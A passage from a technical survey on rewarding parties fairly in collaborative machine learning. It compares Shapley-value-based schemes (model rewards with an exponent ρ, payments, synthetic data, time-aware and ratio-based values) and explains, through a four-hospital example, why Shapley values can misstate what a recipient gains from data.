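### Models of different quality

Sim and colleagues designed a scheme that involves no money, because hospitals mainly want better predictions, there may be no revenue to divide, and some parties with valuable data could not afford to pay. A trusted central party collects all the data and trains a separate model for each party. The reward rᵢ is the performance of party i's model, and it should meet the following conditions.

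| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Non-negativity | rᵢ ≥ 0 for every party |
| Feasibility | rᵢ ≤ v(N) for every party |
| Weak efficiency | rᵢ = v(N) for at least one party |
| Individual rationality | rᵢ ≥ v({i}) for every party |
| Fairness | four requirements, described below |
| Stability (optional) | every coalition S has a member with rᵢ ≥ v(S) |
| Group welfare (as far as possible) | the sum of the rewards is as large as it can be |

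Fairness includes the null player and symmetry axioms. It also requires that if one party's data help some coalition more than another party's data do, and help none less, the first party gets a strictly better model. Stand-alone and leave-one-out scores fail this requirement. In addition, if a party improves its data while everything else stays the same, its reward must rise, unless it already has the best model possible.

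Setting each party's reward equal to its Shapley value would satisfy fairness, but usually nobody would get the full model. Dividing every Shapley value by the largest one, φ_max, and multiplying by v(N), the value of the full model, fixes this. The top contributor then gets the full model, and every other party gets a model whose value is proportional to its Shapley value.

This can leave a party worse off than it was alone. In an example from Sim and colleagues, two parties have data worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together. Their Shapley values are 5 and 3, so the first gets a model worth 8 and the second gets one worth 8 × 3/5 = 4.8, less than the 5 it started with. The cause is diminishing returns, meaning that data add less to a larger pool. When v has this property, called submodularity, a party's Shapley value is at most what its data achieve alone. If its data overlap heavily with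 other parties' data, its Shapley value can be so low that, even after scaling, its model is worth less than the one it could train alone.

Sim and colleagues therefore add an exponent ρ between 0 and 1:

$$r_i = \left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi_{\max}}\right)^{\rho} v(N)$$

Raising a fraction to a power below 1 brings it closer to 1. A lower ρ thus gives everyone but the top contributor a better model, and it preserves the ranking as long as ρ is above zero. Individual rationality sets an upper limit:

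$$\rho \le \min_i \frac{\log\bigl(v(\{i\})/v(N)\bigr)}{\log(\phi_i/\phi_{\max})}$$

The top contributor drops out of this minimum, since it gets the full model at any ρ.

For the four hospitals, φ_max is D's 0.4. At ρ = 1, D gets the full model, worth 1.0, and A, B and C each get a model worth 0.5. They can reach 0.6 alone, so they would do better to stay out. To match that 0.6, ρ must be at most log 0.6 / log 0.5, or about 0.74. At ρ = 0.7 each of them gets a model worth about 0.62, and at ρ = 0.5 one worth about 0.71.

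The lowest limit on ρ among the parties applies to all of them. If ten hospitals held A's records instead of three, ρ could be at most 0.27. The limit also depends on the performance measure. Sim and colleagues use information gain, which counts identical records as separate measurements. If each hospital has one record, A's reward at ρ = 1 is then 0.69, more than the 0.35 it would get alone, so ρ no longer has to be reduced.

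Lowering ρ doesn't make D's model less accurate, but it narrows D's lead over the other hospitals, which matters if they compete for patients or funding. It also weakens the incentive to contribute more. If a party doubles its Shapley value while φ_max and v(N) stay the same, its reward doubles at ρ = 1 but rises by only 62% at ρ = 0.7 and 15% at ρ = 0.2. At ρ = 0 everyone gets the full model, even a party with useless data, which maximises group welfare but violates fairness.

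The theory does not determine which value of ρ below the limit to use. Sim and colleagues suggest that parties might agree on a low value before they know whose data is most valuable. The choice greatly affects A. At ρ = 0.7, A improves by less than 0.02 while D improves by 0.6, although a full copy for A would cost nothing to make.

The same limit of 0.74 ensures stability, because A, B and C cannot reach more than 0.6 by leaving together. But this notion of stability is weak. If A and D left together, both would have models worth 1.0. A would gain 0.38 compared with its reward at ρ = 0.7, and D would be no worse off. The arrangement counts as stable only because D would not gain by leaving, and a small payment from A would be enough to change that.

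### Adding noise to reach the target

Sim and colleagues control the quality of each party's model by adding noise to the training data. The central party could instead train each model on a subset of the pooled data, but the number of possible subsets is enormous, and perhaps none would give exactly the chosen quality. When training A's model, the central party leaves A's own records intact and adds random Gaussian noise to the outcomes (such as diagnoses) in everyone else's. The result ranges from the full model, with no noise, to the model A could have trained alone, with infinite noise. A root-finding algorithm searches for the noise level that gives the required performance. A can't improve its model afterwards by retraining it on its own records, because the model has already used them in full.

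At ρ = 0.7, A's model would correctly diagnose all the patients who resemble A's, but only about 4% of those who resemble D's. At ρ = 1, the formula prescribes a model worth 0.5 for A, but the procedure cannot produce one because A's model is worth 0.6 even with infinite noise.

In a synthetic test of the scheme, three parties had 250 records each. Party 1's records covered the whole range of one input, party 2's covered the lower half and party 3's the upper half. Their Shapley values were 34.57, 29.24 and 30.78, so at ρ = 1 parties 2 and 3 got models worth 85% and 89% of the best one. Every party did better than it would have alone at every ρ. But parties 2 and 3 had complementary data, so they could have done better still by leaving together, unless ρ was low enough to satisfy the stability condition.

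Sim and colleagues also divided real data among three parties in many different ways, using records of 442 diabetes patients and a sample of California house prices. In most cases that satisfied individual rationality in terms of information gain, the model a party received as its reward predicted held-out data better than a model trained on the party's own data. In around 15% of them it predicted worse, so a guarantee about information gain does not guarantee better predictions. This happened where even the full pool offered little or no improvement, so the losses may have been small.

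A test with ten parties and 5,000 synthetic records had a different problem. At ρ = 0.5, the parties received different rewards, but most of their models predicted almost as well as the best one because noisy data were good enough.

### Payments between the parties

Withholding part of a model that costs nothing to copy is wasteful. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2022), in *Trade-off between Payoff and Model Rewards in Shapley-Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, instead give everyone the full model and let money reflect the differences in contribution. Party i receives

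$$p_i = n\phi_i - v(N)$$

and has to pay if this is negative. It is as if every party first paid v(N) for its copy, and the group then handed back all the money in proportion to the Shapley values. Parties with below-average values pay, parties with above-average values receive, and the payments sum to zero. A party with useless data pays the full price, like an outside customer, whereas the scheme of Sim and colleagues would give it nothing.

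Among the four hospitals, A, B and C each pay 0.2 and D receives 0.6. A gets a model worth 1.0 and pays 0.2, so its net result is 0.8, compared with 0.6 alone. In general, party i's net result is nφᵢ, which is at least v({i}) if v never falls as a coalition grows.

Nguyen and colleagues also derive these amounts from payments between pairs. Each party pays the others for what their data add to its own model. B's and C's data add nothing to A's model, so A pays D 0.4, the amount by which its model improves. D's model improves by 0.6, and D pays A, B and C 0.2 each. A's net payment is therefore 0.2, as before. Unlike Shapley values, these payments depend on what data the paying party already has.

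All the amounts are in units of performance, so the parties need an exchange rate between accuracy and money. Nguyen and colleagues assume a single rate for everyone, so a small clinic would pay as much for an extra percentage point of accuracy as a large hospital that treats a hundred times as many patients.

Parties that can't afford the payment get a weaker model. If none of the four hospitals has any money, each can spend only what it earns from the others. A earns 0.2 from D, which pays for half of the 0.4 improvement, so A's model is worth 0.8. D earns 0.2 from each of the other three, so it can afford the full model. Sim and colleagues' formula would give A a model worth 0.8 only if ρ were about 0.32. To produce the weaker model, the central party starts with a model trained on A's data and continues training it on the pool until its accuracy reaches the target.

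Nguyen and colleagues tried this on a standard set of handwritten digits with five parties, which held only zeros, ones and twos, zeros to threes, threes to fives, and sixes to nines. With no money available, the rule assigned the party with only zeros an improvement of about 9 percentage points in accuracy. When that party alone received a budget of 0.3, its improvement rose to about 40 points. The party with ones and twos still had no budget, but its improvement rose from 18 to 24 points because it earned more from the party with only zeros and spent the income on other parties' data. The whole 0.3 ended up with the party that held sixes to nines, the only one with those digits.

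Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs*, combine money and rewards for parties that will not share data or model parameters. Each party's model makes predictions for a public set of cases, and a host combines them in a weighted average. A party's contribution is its average weight, which is also its Shapley value because Hu and colleagues define a coalition's value as the sum of its members' weights. The host therefore doesn't have to train a model for any coalition. In return, each party gets some of the combined predictions to train on and can buy more.

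Suppose A, B, C and D had weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and A paid 0.1. A would get extra predictions worth 0.1/(1 − 0.2) = 0.125. The host would divide A's payment among the others by weight, giving 0.05 to D and 0.025 each to B and C. A would thus pay B and C even if their predictions were the same as its own, whereas under the bilateral payments of Nguyen and colleagues it would then pay them nothing.

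The guarantee against loss is only approximate here. A party's error can rise by up to ε, which depends on how much data the party has and how much its cases differ from the public ones. Hu and colleagues report that no party ended up worse off in practice, but they give no figures in their three-page abstract.

### Changing the reward or the score

A trained model ties its recipient to one task and one design. Tay, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Collaboration in Machine Learning via Synthetic Data Rewards*, hand out synthetic data instead, which a party can use to train any model it likes. A mediator trains a generative model on the pool and draws artificial records from it. The reward is now the value of a party's own data and its synthetic records combined:

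$$r_i = \max\left\{v(\{i\}),\ \left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi_{\max}}\right)^{\rho} v^*\right\}$$

Here v* is the highest reward any party gets. No party i can get less than v({i}), because every party keeps its own data. But a party whose reward is exactly v({i}) gets no synthetic data, which would happen to hospital A at ρ = 1. Rewards at this minimum can also violate the fairness condition, since they no longer follow the parties' contributions.

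Tay and colleagues therefore choose ρ and v* by linear programming, so that the proportional part of the formula never falls below v({i}). Its objective rewards a high v* and a ρ close to 1. If accuracy is the measure and there is enough synthetic data to bring any of the four hospitals to 1.0, the program would set ρ at the limit of 0.74. A would then get exactly 0.6, so it would still gain nothing.

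The mediator picks synthetic records for a party one at a time until the party reaches its target, favouring records that most increase the value of the party's data. Value means closeness to the pooled data, measured by a statistical distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. A party therefore tends to receive the kinds of record it lacks.

In tests with five simulated parties, Tay and colleagues correlated each party's Shapley value with the accuracy of a classifier trained on its real and synthetic data. When each party specialised in different classes, the correlations were 0.52 for credit-card transactions, 0.46 for handwritten digits and 0.17 for small photographs. They were 0.79, 0.34 and 0.84 when two of the parties had data on every class. Parties with broader data would probably have had more accurate classifiers even without the synthetic data they received as a reward, so these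 correlations don't isolate its effect.

The Shapley value ignores the order in which parties actually join, yet a hospital that shares its records before the others risks nobody following. In *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) want early joiners to earn more, but they show that dividing Shapley values by joining time does not work. Suppose two parties have data worth 0.2 each alone and 1 together, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If one joins four periods late and the mediator divides its value by five, it gets 0.1, less than the 0.2 its data is worth alone.

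One of their rules computes Shapley values in every period for the parties present, then takes a weighted average over the periods. The other computes them once, but discounts each gain from combining datasets according to when the last of the parties involved joined. The guarantees for both rules require pooled data to be worth at least as much as the separate datasets added together. Accuracy rarely meets this requirement. A and B each reach 0.6 alone, but they also reach only 0.6 together, not 1.2. Chen and colleagues suggest scoring a coalition by the accuracy lost when it leaves the full pool, which gives the same Shapley values. For a single party this score is the leave-one-out value, so A alone is worth zero. The guarantee that A will do no worse than it would alone then no longer ensures that A gets at least the 0.6 accuracy it can reach by itself.

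Oddly, one hospital's late arrival can also reduce the rewards of hospitals that joined on time. Suppose A, in the four-hospital example, joins one period after the others, and both periods count equally. B and C earn nothing in the first period, because the full pool would lose no accuracy without them as long as it had A's records. In the second period A, B and C earn 0.2 each. All three average 0.1, so A's delay halves the rewards of B and C, and they earn no more than A for being on time. The discounting rule also treats the three alike.

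The rules favoured early joiners when the parties' data differed. In a synthetic test, party 1's data were slightly more valuable than party 2's and much more valuable than party 3's. Party 1 fell behind party 2 if it joined three periods late, or two periods late under settings that gave more weight to timing, but it never fell behind party 3. On handwritten digits, late joiners generally got worse models, though not at every step. Chen and colleagues attribute the exceptions to approximation errors and randomness in training.

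In *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025) measure a party's contribution by the ratio of performance after it joins to performance before, minus one, instead of by the difference. Raising accuracy from 10% to 20% counts as 1.0, and raising it from 90% to 92% counts as about 0.02. They write that the ordinary Shapley value would favour the second improvement, but this is a mistake, because the first adds 10 points and the second only 2. The two measures do rank contributions differently when one party raises accuracy from 10% to 20% and another raises it from 50% to 90%.

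The first party to join gets no credit, because its gain would have to be divided by the empty pool's performance, which is zero. Hospital A then earns credit only if it joins second, right after D, when accuracy rises from 0.4 to 1.0, a relative gain of 1.5. This happens in one order out of twelve, so A's value is 0.125, while D's is 0.5. At ρ = 1, A's model would be worth 0.25, and individual rationality would require a ρ of at most 0.37. If D withdrew, A, B and C would all have values of zero, and the formula would be undefined.

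The only test uses seven artificial parties and computes v from a formula instead of by training. Filter and colleagues report that weaker parties did better under the ratio-based value than under the ordinary one, but their own formula gives the opposite result. At ρ = 1, the weakest party gets about 13% of the strongest party's reward, compared with 22% under the ordinary Shapley value.

Their theoretical result is more useful. If ρ is limited, the ratio-based value satisfies the same conditions as Sim and colleagues' scheme, except for a slightly weaker form of fairness. Those conditions therefore allow more than one rule, whereas Shapley's axioms allow only one when a fixed total is divided. Parties who accept all the conditions could still disagree about who gets which model.

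| Rule | A, B and C (each) | D |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing $1 million in proportion to values | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Model rewards, ρ = 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Model rewards, ρ = 0.7 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Full models with payments | 1.0, pays 0.2 | 1.0, receives 0.6 |
| The same rule when nobody has money | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Synthetic data, ρ set by linear program | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Ratio-based model rewards, ρ = 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

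### How good a reward, but not which data

Every entry in the table except the revenue rule sets a target for how well a party's model or data should perform, but models that meet the same target can still differ. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of reaching a given reward value: adding noise, and giving the pooled data less weight in training, as if there were fewer records. On synthetic, housing and diabetes data, the models trained with reduced weight predicted better than the noisy ones with the same reward value, and their performance varied less.

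A single score also leaves out qualities that some parties may care about more than accuracy. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) used approximate Shapley values to measure how much each party contributed to a model's tolerance of noisy data, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs and fairness between groups. No party contributed the most to all three, and the three measures were largely independent.

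Even if the parties agree on accuracy, the target does not determine which data a party should get. Suppose D's patients have one of two diseases, each making up 20% of the test set. A model worth 0.8 to hospital A could cover either disease. If A often sees one disease and never the other, only one of these models would improve its diagnoses, though both score 0.8. The synthetic-data rule comes closest to addressing this because it picks records that a party lacks, but it compares the party's data with the whole pool, not with the patients the party will treat.

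## Why a dataset's Shapley value can differ from what its recipient gains

A party deciding which data to accept needs to know how much they would improve its own model. If party r holds its own data and receives the data of a group of other parties T, the recipient's gain is

$$g_r(T) = v_r(\{r\} \cup T) - v_r(\{r\})$$

where v_r measures a model's performance on r's own task. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, use this difference as the criterion for choosing which hospital's records to add to another hospital's training set.

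Suppose for now that all four hospitals treat the same 60/40 mix of patients found in the test set, so v_r is the same v for each hospital.

| Data received | Sum of Shapley values | A's gain | D's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |

The records of B and C together add nothing to A's model, while D's add 0.4. Yet both sets have a total Shapley value of 0.4, so by that measure A should be indifferent between them. B's Shapley value of 0.2 also matches no hospital's gain from B's records, since A and C gain nothing and D gains 0.6.

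Shapley values can also rank individual datasets in the wrong order for a recipient. If 90% of patients resembled A's and 10% resembled D's, B would have a Shapley value of 0.3 and D only 0.1, but A would still gain nothing from B's records and 0.1 from D's.

B may still deserve credit for its records, which would have been useful if A and C had not taken part. The problem arises when someone uses that credit to decide who should receive which data.

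### Averaging over coalitions that will never form

A's gain from D's data is D's marginal contribution to the coalition {A}. With four parties, that contribution has a weight of 1/12 in D's Shapley value. The other 11/12 of the weight falls on coalitions that don't matter to A if it is considering only D's data.

The giver joins before the recipient in half of all orders, so half the weight in any Shapley value falls on coalitions that lack the recipient's data. When A is the recipient, B's whole value comes from this half, because B adds nothing once A has joined. B adds 0.6 to the empty coalition, which contributes 0.15 to B's value, and 0.6 to {D}, which contributes the remaining 0.05.

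Si and Pei (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions*, give a formula for the gap between two parties' values, which simplifies to

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{1}{(n-1)\binom{n-2}{|S|}}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr]$$

The sum covers every coalition that contains neither party, and the weights add up to 1. For D and B, these coalitions are the empty one, {A}, {C} and {A, C}. D's data do 0.2 worse than B's on their own (weight 1/3), but 0.4 better when added to {A} (1/6), {C} (1/6) or {A, C} (1/3). The weighted average is 0.2, which is how much D's Shapley value exceeds B's. If A is choosing one dataset to add to its own, only the comparison at {A} matters, where D's data do 0.4 better. With ten parties, the weight on that comparison would be 1/72.

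Computing Shapley values also requires deciding how to score coalitions that nobody would use to train a model. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* gives the example of a business that fits an ordinary regression with 100 input variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution. The analyst could switch to a method that works with small samples or score these small coalitions as if they had no data. Both choices are defensible, and neither changes the model the business uses.

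The analyst's choice of the size below which a coalition counts as untrained can change the Shapley values a great deal. In one experiment, analysts varied this cutoff up to 10% of the data. On a credit dataset, this could change the median record's payout by about five times the average payout, and some records' payouts by up to fifteen times. The problem is probably smaller for organisations than for individual records, because organisations usually hold enough data to train some kind of model, but it does not vanish. If the analyst scored {D} as zero because D's records alone were too few to train on, D's Shapley value would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 and the other hospitals' values would rise to 0.23, but A would still gain 0.4 from D's records.

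### What the recipient already holds

Two recipients with the same task can gain different amounts from the same data if one already has similar data. Ai, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing*, give the example of a company that wants *New York Times* articles for a system that looks up text to answer questions. The articles are worth less to the company if it already has the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

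In the model with a single unknown number, one more record increases the information gain by 0.20 for a hospital that already has one record, but by only 0.005 for a hospital that has 99. The record's Shapley value is the same for both hospitals.

Ai and colleagues propose valuing data by how much it adds to the buyer's existing information, and argue that this captures economic value better than an average over many possible training sets. The buyer already has its current model, so valuing one bundle takes only one more training run. Finding the best bundle is harder, because a recipient with nine potential givers has 511 possible bundles.

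In large groups, the Shapley value depends on a comparison with the wrong dataset from the recipient's point of view. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* represents each dataset by its average features, μᵢ for party i and μ* for the population of data owners, and performance by a smooth function F of these averages. When many parties take part, the sign of i's value depends on

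$$c_i = \nabla F(\mu^*) \cdot (\mu_i - \mu^*)$$

The gradient ∇F gives the direction in which a change in the mix of data would improve performance fastest. The same approximation for a recipient r that adds a small dataset i to its own has μ_r in place of μ*:

$$g_r(\{i\}) \approx \frac{n_i}{n_r + n_i}\; \nabla F(\mu_r) \cdot (\mu_i - \mu_r)$$

A dataset with the population's mix, whose cᵢ is zero, could therefore still help a hospital whose own patients are unusual. Conversely, an unusual dataset may have a high Shapley value but be no use to a recipient whose data are unusual in the same way. In the four-hospital example, if 100 hospitals held A's records instead of three, each would have a Shapley value of 0.006, but D would still gain 0.6 from any one of them.

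### Overlap and complementarity

Shapley values can be added together even for overlapping or complementary datasets, whose gains cannot. B and C have a combined value of 0.4, but that sum doesn't show that they hold the same records.

When data have diminishing returns, a recipient with no data gains the most from a dataset, and its gain is the dataset's stand-alone performance. A recipient that already has everybody else's data gains the least, and its gain is the leave-one-out value. For A's records, these gains are 0.6 and 0, and the Shapley value of 0.2 lies between them.

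Complementary datasets have the opposite pattern. Akrami and Chaudhury (2026), in *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange*, cite medical models that combine tissue images with genetic markers. Suppose one party has the images and another has the genetic data for the same patients, and a model needs both to improve a diagnosis by 0.4. Each dataset then has a Shapley value of 0.2. A hospital with neither dataset would gain nothing from receiving just one. The party with the images would gain the full 0.4 from the genetic data, twice that dataset's Shapley value.

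The difference also matters for prices. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) points out that sellers paid their leave-one-out values receive more than they would under Shapley payments if their data are complementary, and less if their data overlap. In the example with images and genetic data, leave-one-out payments would be 0.4 each, adding up to twice the total improvement.

Two datasets with equal Shapley values are not necessarily interchangeable. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* attributes this to training data being good for different cases. A dataset contributes less alongside data that are good for the same cases and may contribute more alongside data that are good for different ones. The Shapley values alone don't show which of these applies.

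### One test set for parties with different tasks

So far, every hospital has had the same task, but Sim and colleagues imagine one hospital that cares most about women and another that cares most about young patients. Suppose both can already diagnose young women. The first hospital also treats an equal number of older women, and the second an equal number of young men. Two other parties offer data, one with records of older women and the other with records of young men. As before, a model diagnoses a patient correctly if its training data includes similar patients.

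On a shared test set with equal numbers of all three groups, each of the two offered datasets has a Shapley value of 1/3. But the records of older women would raise only the first hospital's accuracy, from 0.5 to 1.0, and the records of young men would raise only the second's, by the same amount.

Changing the test set can't fix this. If it contained twice as many older women, the Shapley values would be 1/2 for the records of older women and 1/4 for those of young men, but the two hospitals' gains would stay the same because their patients would not have changed. Even a test set that suited both hospitals today could become outdated. Sim and colleagues note that the cases a party needs to predict are likely to change over time.

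Using information gain avoids having to agree on a test set, but it doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Ai and colleagues, a buyer wants to predict an outcome at inputs (1, 1). The outcome is the sum of the two inputs, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient, plus noise. The seller has two measurements, one at (1, 3) and the other at (3, 1).

If the seller supplies only the average of the two measurements, the variance of the quantity the buyer wants to predict falls from 2 to 2/17, the same as with both measurements. If the seller supplies only the difference between them, the variance stays at 2. The difference still provides information about the coefficients, which a different buyer might find useful. With a noise variance of 1, its information gain is ½ ln 5, or about 0.80, compared with 1.42 for the average.

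Data from elsewhere can also make a recipient's model worse. Shen and colleagues studied predictions of death among intensive-care patients, using a database that covers 208 American hospitals. In one case, a hospital that had used all its own records could add those of any of 11 others, but none of the additions was guaranteed to help. More records generally improve a model, but records from a different kind of patient can make it less accurate for the patients it will be used on. If a hospital with 1,000 records adds 3,000 from elsewhere, three quarters of its training data come from other hospitals' patients.

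*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports that adding outside data made a model worse at separating abnormal images from normal ones in one screening cohort. The model's area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.737 when it was trained on the cohort's own data. Adding abnormal cases from either of two outside datasets reduced it to about 0.64, and adding both reduced it to 0.620.

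The outside images were all abnormal, so the model could have learned to recognise where an image came from instead of what disease looks like. Including normal images from the same supplier might have reduced the harm to the model. The study therefore shows that a recipient's gain can be negative, but gives little evidence of how often this happens when hospitals pool complete datasets.

A recipient that can discard data can avoid such losses. Si and Pei assume that performance never falls as data are added, because users have an incentive to look for the most useful part of what they receive. But a hospital has to test the data on its own patients to find that part, since data with a positive Shapley value on a shared test set may still not help those patients.

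### What Shapley values alone cannot reveal

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that no rule for using Shapley values works for every utility function, though another rule might do better than adding the values up.

Two games illustrate the problem. Both have three clients and a test set with equal numbers of three kinds of case. In the first game, each client holds data on a different kind. In the second, clients 1 and 2 hold the same data, which cover the first two kinds, and client 3 holds data on the third.

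| Coalition | Each client has a different kind | Clients 1 and 2 have the same data |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| {2} | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| {3} | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {1, 2} | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| {1, 3} | 2/3 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 2/3 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 |

Consider two games with three clients. In the first, each client has a different kind of data, and all pairs are equally good. In the second, clients 1 and 2 have the same data, and the best pairs are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Client 1 would gain 1/3 from client 2's data in the first game and nothing in the second. But it can't tell from the Shapley values which game it is in, because every client's value is 1/3 in both.

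Choosing client 3's data would be safe in both of these games. But if clients 1 and 3 had the same data, the Shapley values would again be 1/3 each, and client 3's data would be useless to client 1.

The theorem covers any test that takes only the Shapley values as input and decides whether one set of data, S₁, performs worse than another, S₂. The test may involve chance, so let h be the probability that it declares S₁ worse. Wang and colleagues judge it by two worst cases. The true-negative rate is the lowest value of 1 − h over all utility functions for which S₁ is at least as good as S₂. The true-positive rate is the lowest value of h over all those for which S₁ is worse. They prove that

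$$\text{true-negative rate} + \text{true-positive rate} \le 1$$

for any two different sets, provided that neither is empty or the full pool and that there are at least three parties. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no test can beat it by this measure. The comparison includes the choice a recipient faces, because S₁ and S₂ can both contain the recipient's own data.

For any list of Shapley values, Wang and colleagues construct two utility functions that both produce those values but rank S₁ and S₂ in opposite ways. The test receives the same input in both cases, so h is the same. The test is right with probability 1 − h in one case and h in the other, and these probabilities add up to 1.

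Such pairs exist because the Shapley formula reduces 2ⁿ − 1 performance figures to n values. For the three clients, it reduces seven figures to three values, and for ten parties, it reduces 1,023 figures to ten values.

To change a utility function without changing its Shapley values, choose a group T of at least two parties and add the function

$$u_T(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ contains exactly one member of } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

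The first member of T to join adds 1, and the second subtracts 1. Each member is equally likely to be first or second, so its average contribution is zero. The two games in the table differ by one third of this function for T = {1, 2}. That difference is the overlap between the two clients' data, and it does not affect the Shapley values.

Wang and colleagues extend the result to a class of semivalues that includes the Banzhaf and leave-one-out values. The Banzhaf values are also 1/3 for every client in both games. The leave-one-out values differ between the games, at 1/3 each in one and 0, 0 and 1/3 in the other. In general, leave-one-out values correctly rank any two sets that each lack just one party, so the extension can't apply to those comparisons. But they don't depend on how smaller coalitions perform, so with four hospitals they can't be used to identify the best pair of datasets.

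The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it allows any utility function. The proof adds u_T in arbitrarily large amounts, which can produce accuracies above 100% or below zero. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* argues that the negative result need not carry over to machine learning, where utility functions come from real datasets and models and so are not arbitrary. The theorem also uses a worst-case measure, so one misleading utility function of each kind is enough to bring the sum down to 1. It shows that the method can fail, but experiments are needed to find out how often. Shapley rankings can work well in some settings, such as pools that mix clean and mislabelled records.

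If performance never falls as data are added, a party with a Shapley value of zero adds nothing to any coalition, so no recipient with the same task gains from its data. Small positive values are less informative. A party's contribution to a lone recipient has a weight of 1/(n(n − 1)) in its Shapley value, so the recipient's gain can be up to n(n − 1) times that value. With ten parties, a Shapley value of 0.001 guarantees only that the gain is at most 0.09.

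The three-client games, however, do not need such extreme functions. In both games, accuracy stays between 0 and 1 and never falls as data are added, and two clients could plausibly have the same data. The reply makes the theorem less worrying but does not remove the problem that recipients face.

In a small collaboration, an analyst who has trained a model for every coalition can avoid this problem, because they already know each v(S) and can look up what A would gain from D's data. The theorem applies when the analyst passes on only the Shapley values, or has used a shortcut, such as the nearest-neighbour formula, that never evaluates the coalitions.

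### A separate Shapley value for each recipient

A natural fix is to compute the values separately for each recipient, on its own task and with its own data already in place. Bhaskara, Gollapudi and colleagues (2024) do this in *Data Exchange Markets via Utility Balancing*, for organisations that exchange data without money. For each recipient r, they define a utility function over the other parties only, which measures r's gain as the improvement in its model when it receives their data. They then use the Shapley formula to divide that gain among the givers.

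The repair works for A, giving values that exactly match its gains. The records of B and C add nothing to any bundle A could receive, so both get zero, and D gets 0.4. The repair also allows for different tasks, because A can use its own patients as the test set.

For a dataset's value to reflect what the recipient gains, every combination being scored must include the recipient's own data. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *A Coalition Formation Game Approach for Personalized Federated Learning*, also compute separate values for each recipient, using its own validation data, to build it a personalised model. The recipient downloads some of the other parties' models, averages them in different combinations and scores the results. But its own model is treated as one of the players, so some combinations leave it out.

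If A did the same with the four hospitals' data, and its patients had the usual 60/40 mix, it would get the original values of 0.2 each for A, B and C, and 0.4 for D. B and C would receive credit for replacing data that A will never lose. Wu and colleagues want to identify which clients have relevant data and to weight their models, and B and C are relevant for that purpose. The scores are less suitable for deciding whether A needs B's records.

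Even when Shapley values are computed with D's own data already included, they can differ from what D gains. A, B and C have identical records, so they split D's gain of 0.6 equally and each gets a value of 0.2. But any one of them would give D the full 0.6, and the other two would then add nothing. The values of the datasets D receives add up to its actual gain only if it receives all three.

| Data D receives | Sum of recipient-specific values | D's gain |
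|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A, B and C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose D had to pay 0.3, in units of accuracy, for each dataset. If it went by their Shapley values of 0.2, it would buy none, even though buying one would leave it 0.3 better off.

Bhaskara and colleagues use a similar example, in which several parties with identical data and one with unique data all give to the same recipient. The identical data and the unique data each add 0.5. If three parties hold the identical data, the Shapley formula gives each of them 1/6 and gives the party with unique data 0.5. Dividing the total in proportion to what each dataset would add alone gives each of the four parties 0.25. Bhaskara and colleagues consider the Shapley shares a better reflection of the actual contributions. That is sensible for assigning credit, but it doesn't help the recipient decide how many of the identical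 datasets to ask for.

A dataset's Shapley value can differ from what its recipient gains even when no datasets are exact duplicates. In another of their examples, a party estimates an average from its own sample, and others can give it more observations from the same population. Suppose there are two givers, each with a sample as large as the recipient's, and the variance of the recipient's estimate starts at 1. One extra sample reduces the variance to 1/2, and both reduce it to 1/3. The total reduction is 2/3, so each giver's Shapley share is 1/3, but the first sample to arrive reduces the variance by 1/2, and the second by only 1/6.

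One can also recompute the shares for whatever bundle the recipient actually gets, as Bhaskara and colleagues do. A's share of D's gain is then 0.6 if D receives A's data alone, 0.3 if it also receives B's, and 0.2 if it receives C's as well. The shares always add up to D's gain, but A's share depends on what others give. Akrami and Chaudhury show that when the recipient's utility has diminishing returns, one giver's share never rises as another gives more. They also show that it never falls when the datasets are complementary, meaning that each makes the others more useful. In the example with tissue images and genetic data, a hospital that had neither would owe the supplier of the images nothing if it received only the images, but 0.2 once it also received the genetic data.

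Recomputed shares can determine how much credit each giver has earned, and some exchange schemes use them for this. They do not help choose the bundle, because computing them requires first knowing how much the recipient gains from it.

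## When Shapley rankings pick useful data: conditions and experiments

Researchers have mainly tested how often Shapley values mislead on real data by ranking individual training examples by Shapley value. They train a model on the highest-ranked examples and compare it with one trained on a random selection.

### Early successes and later failures

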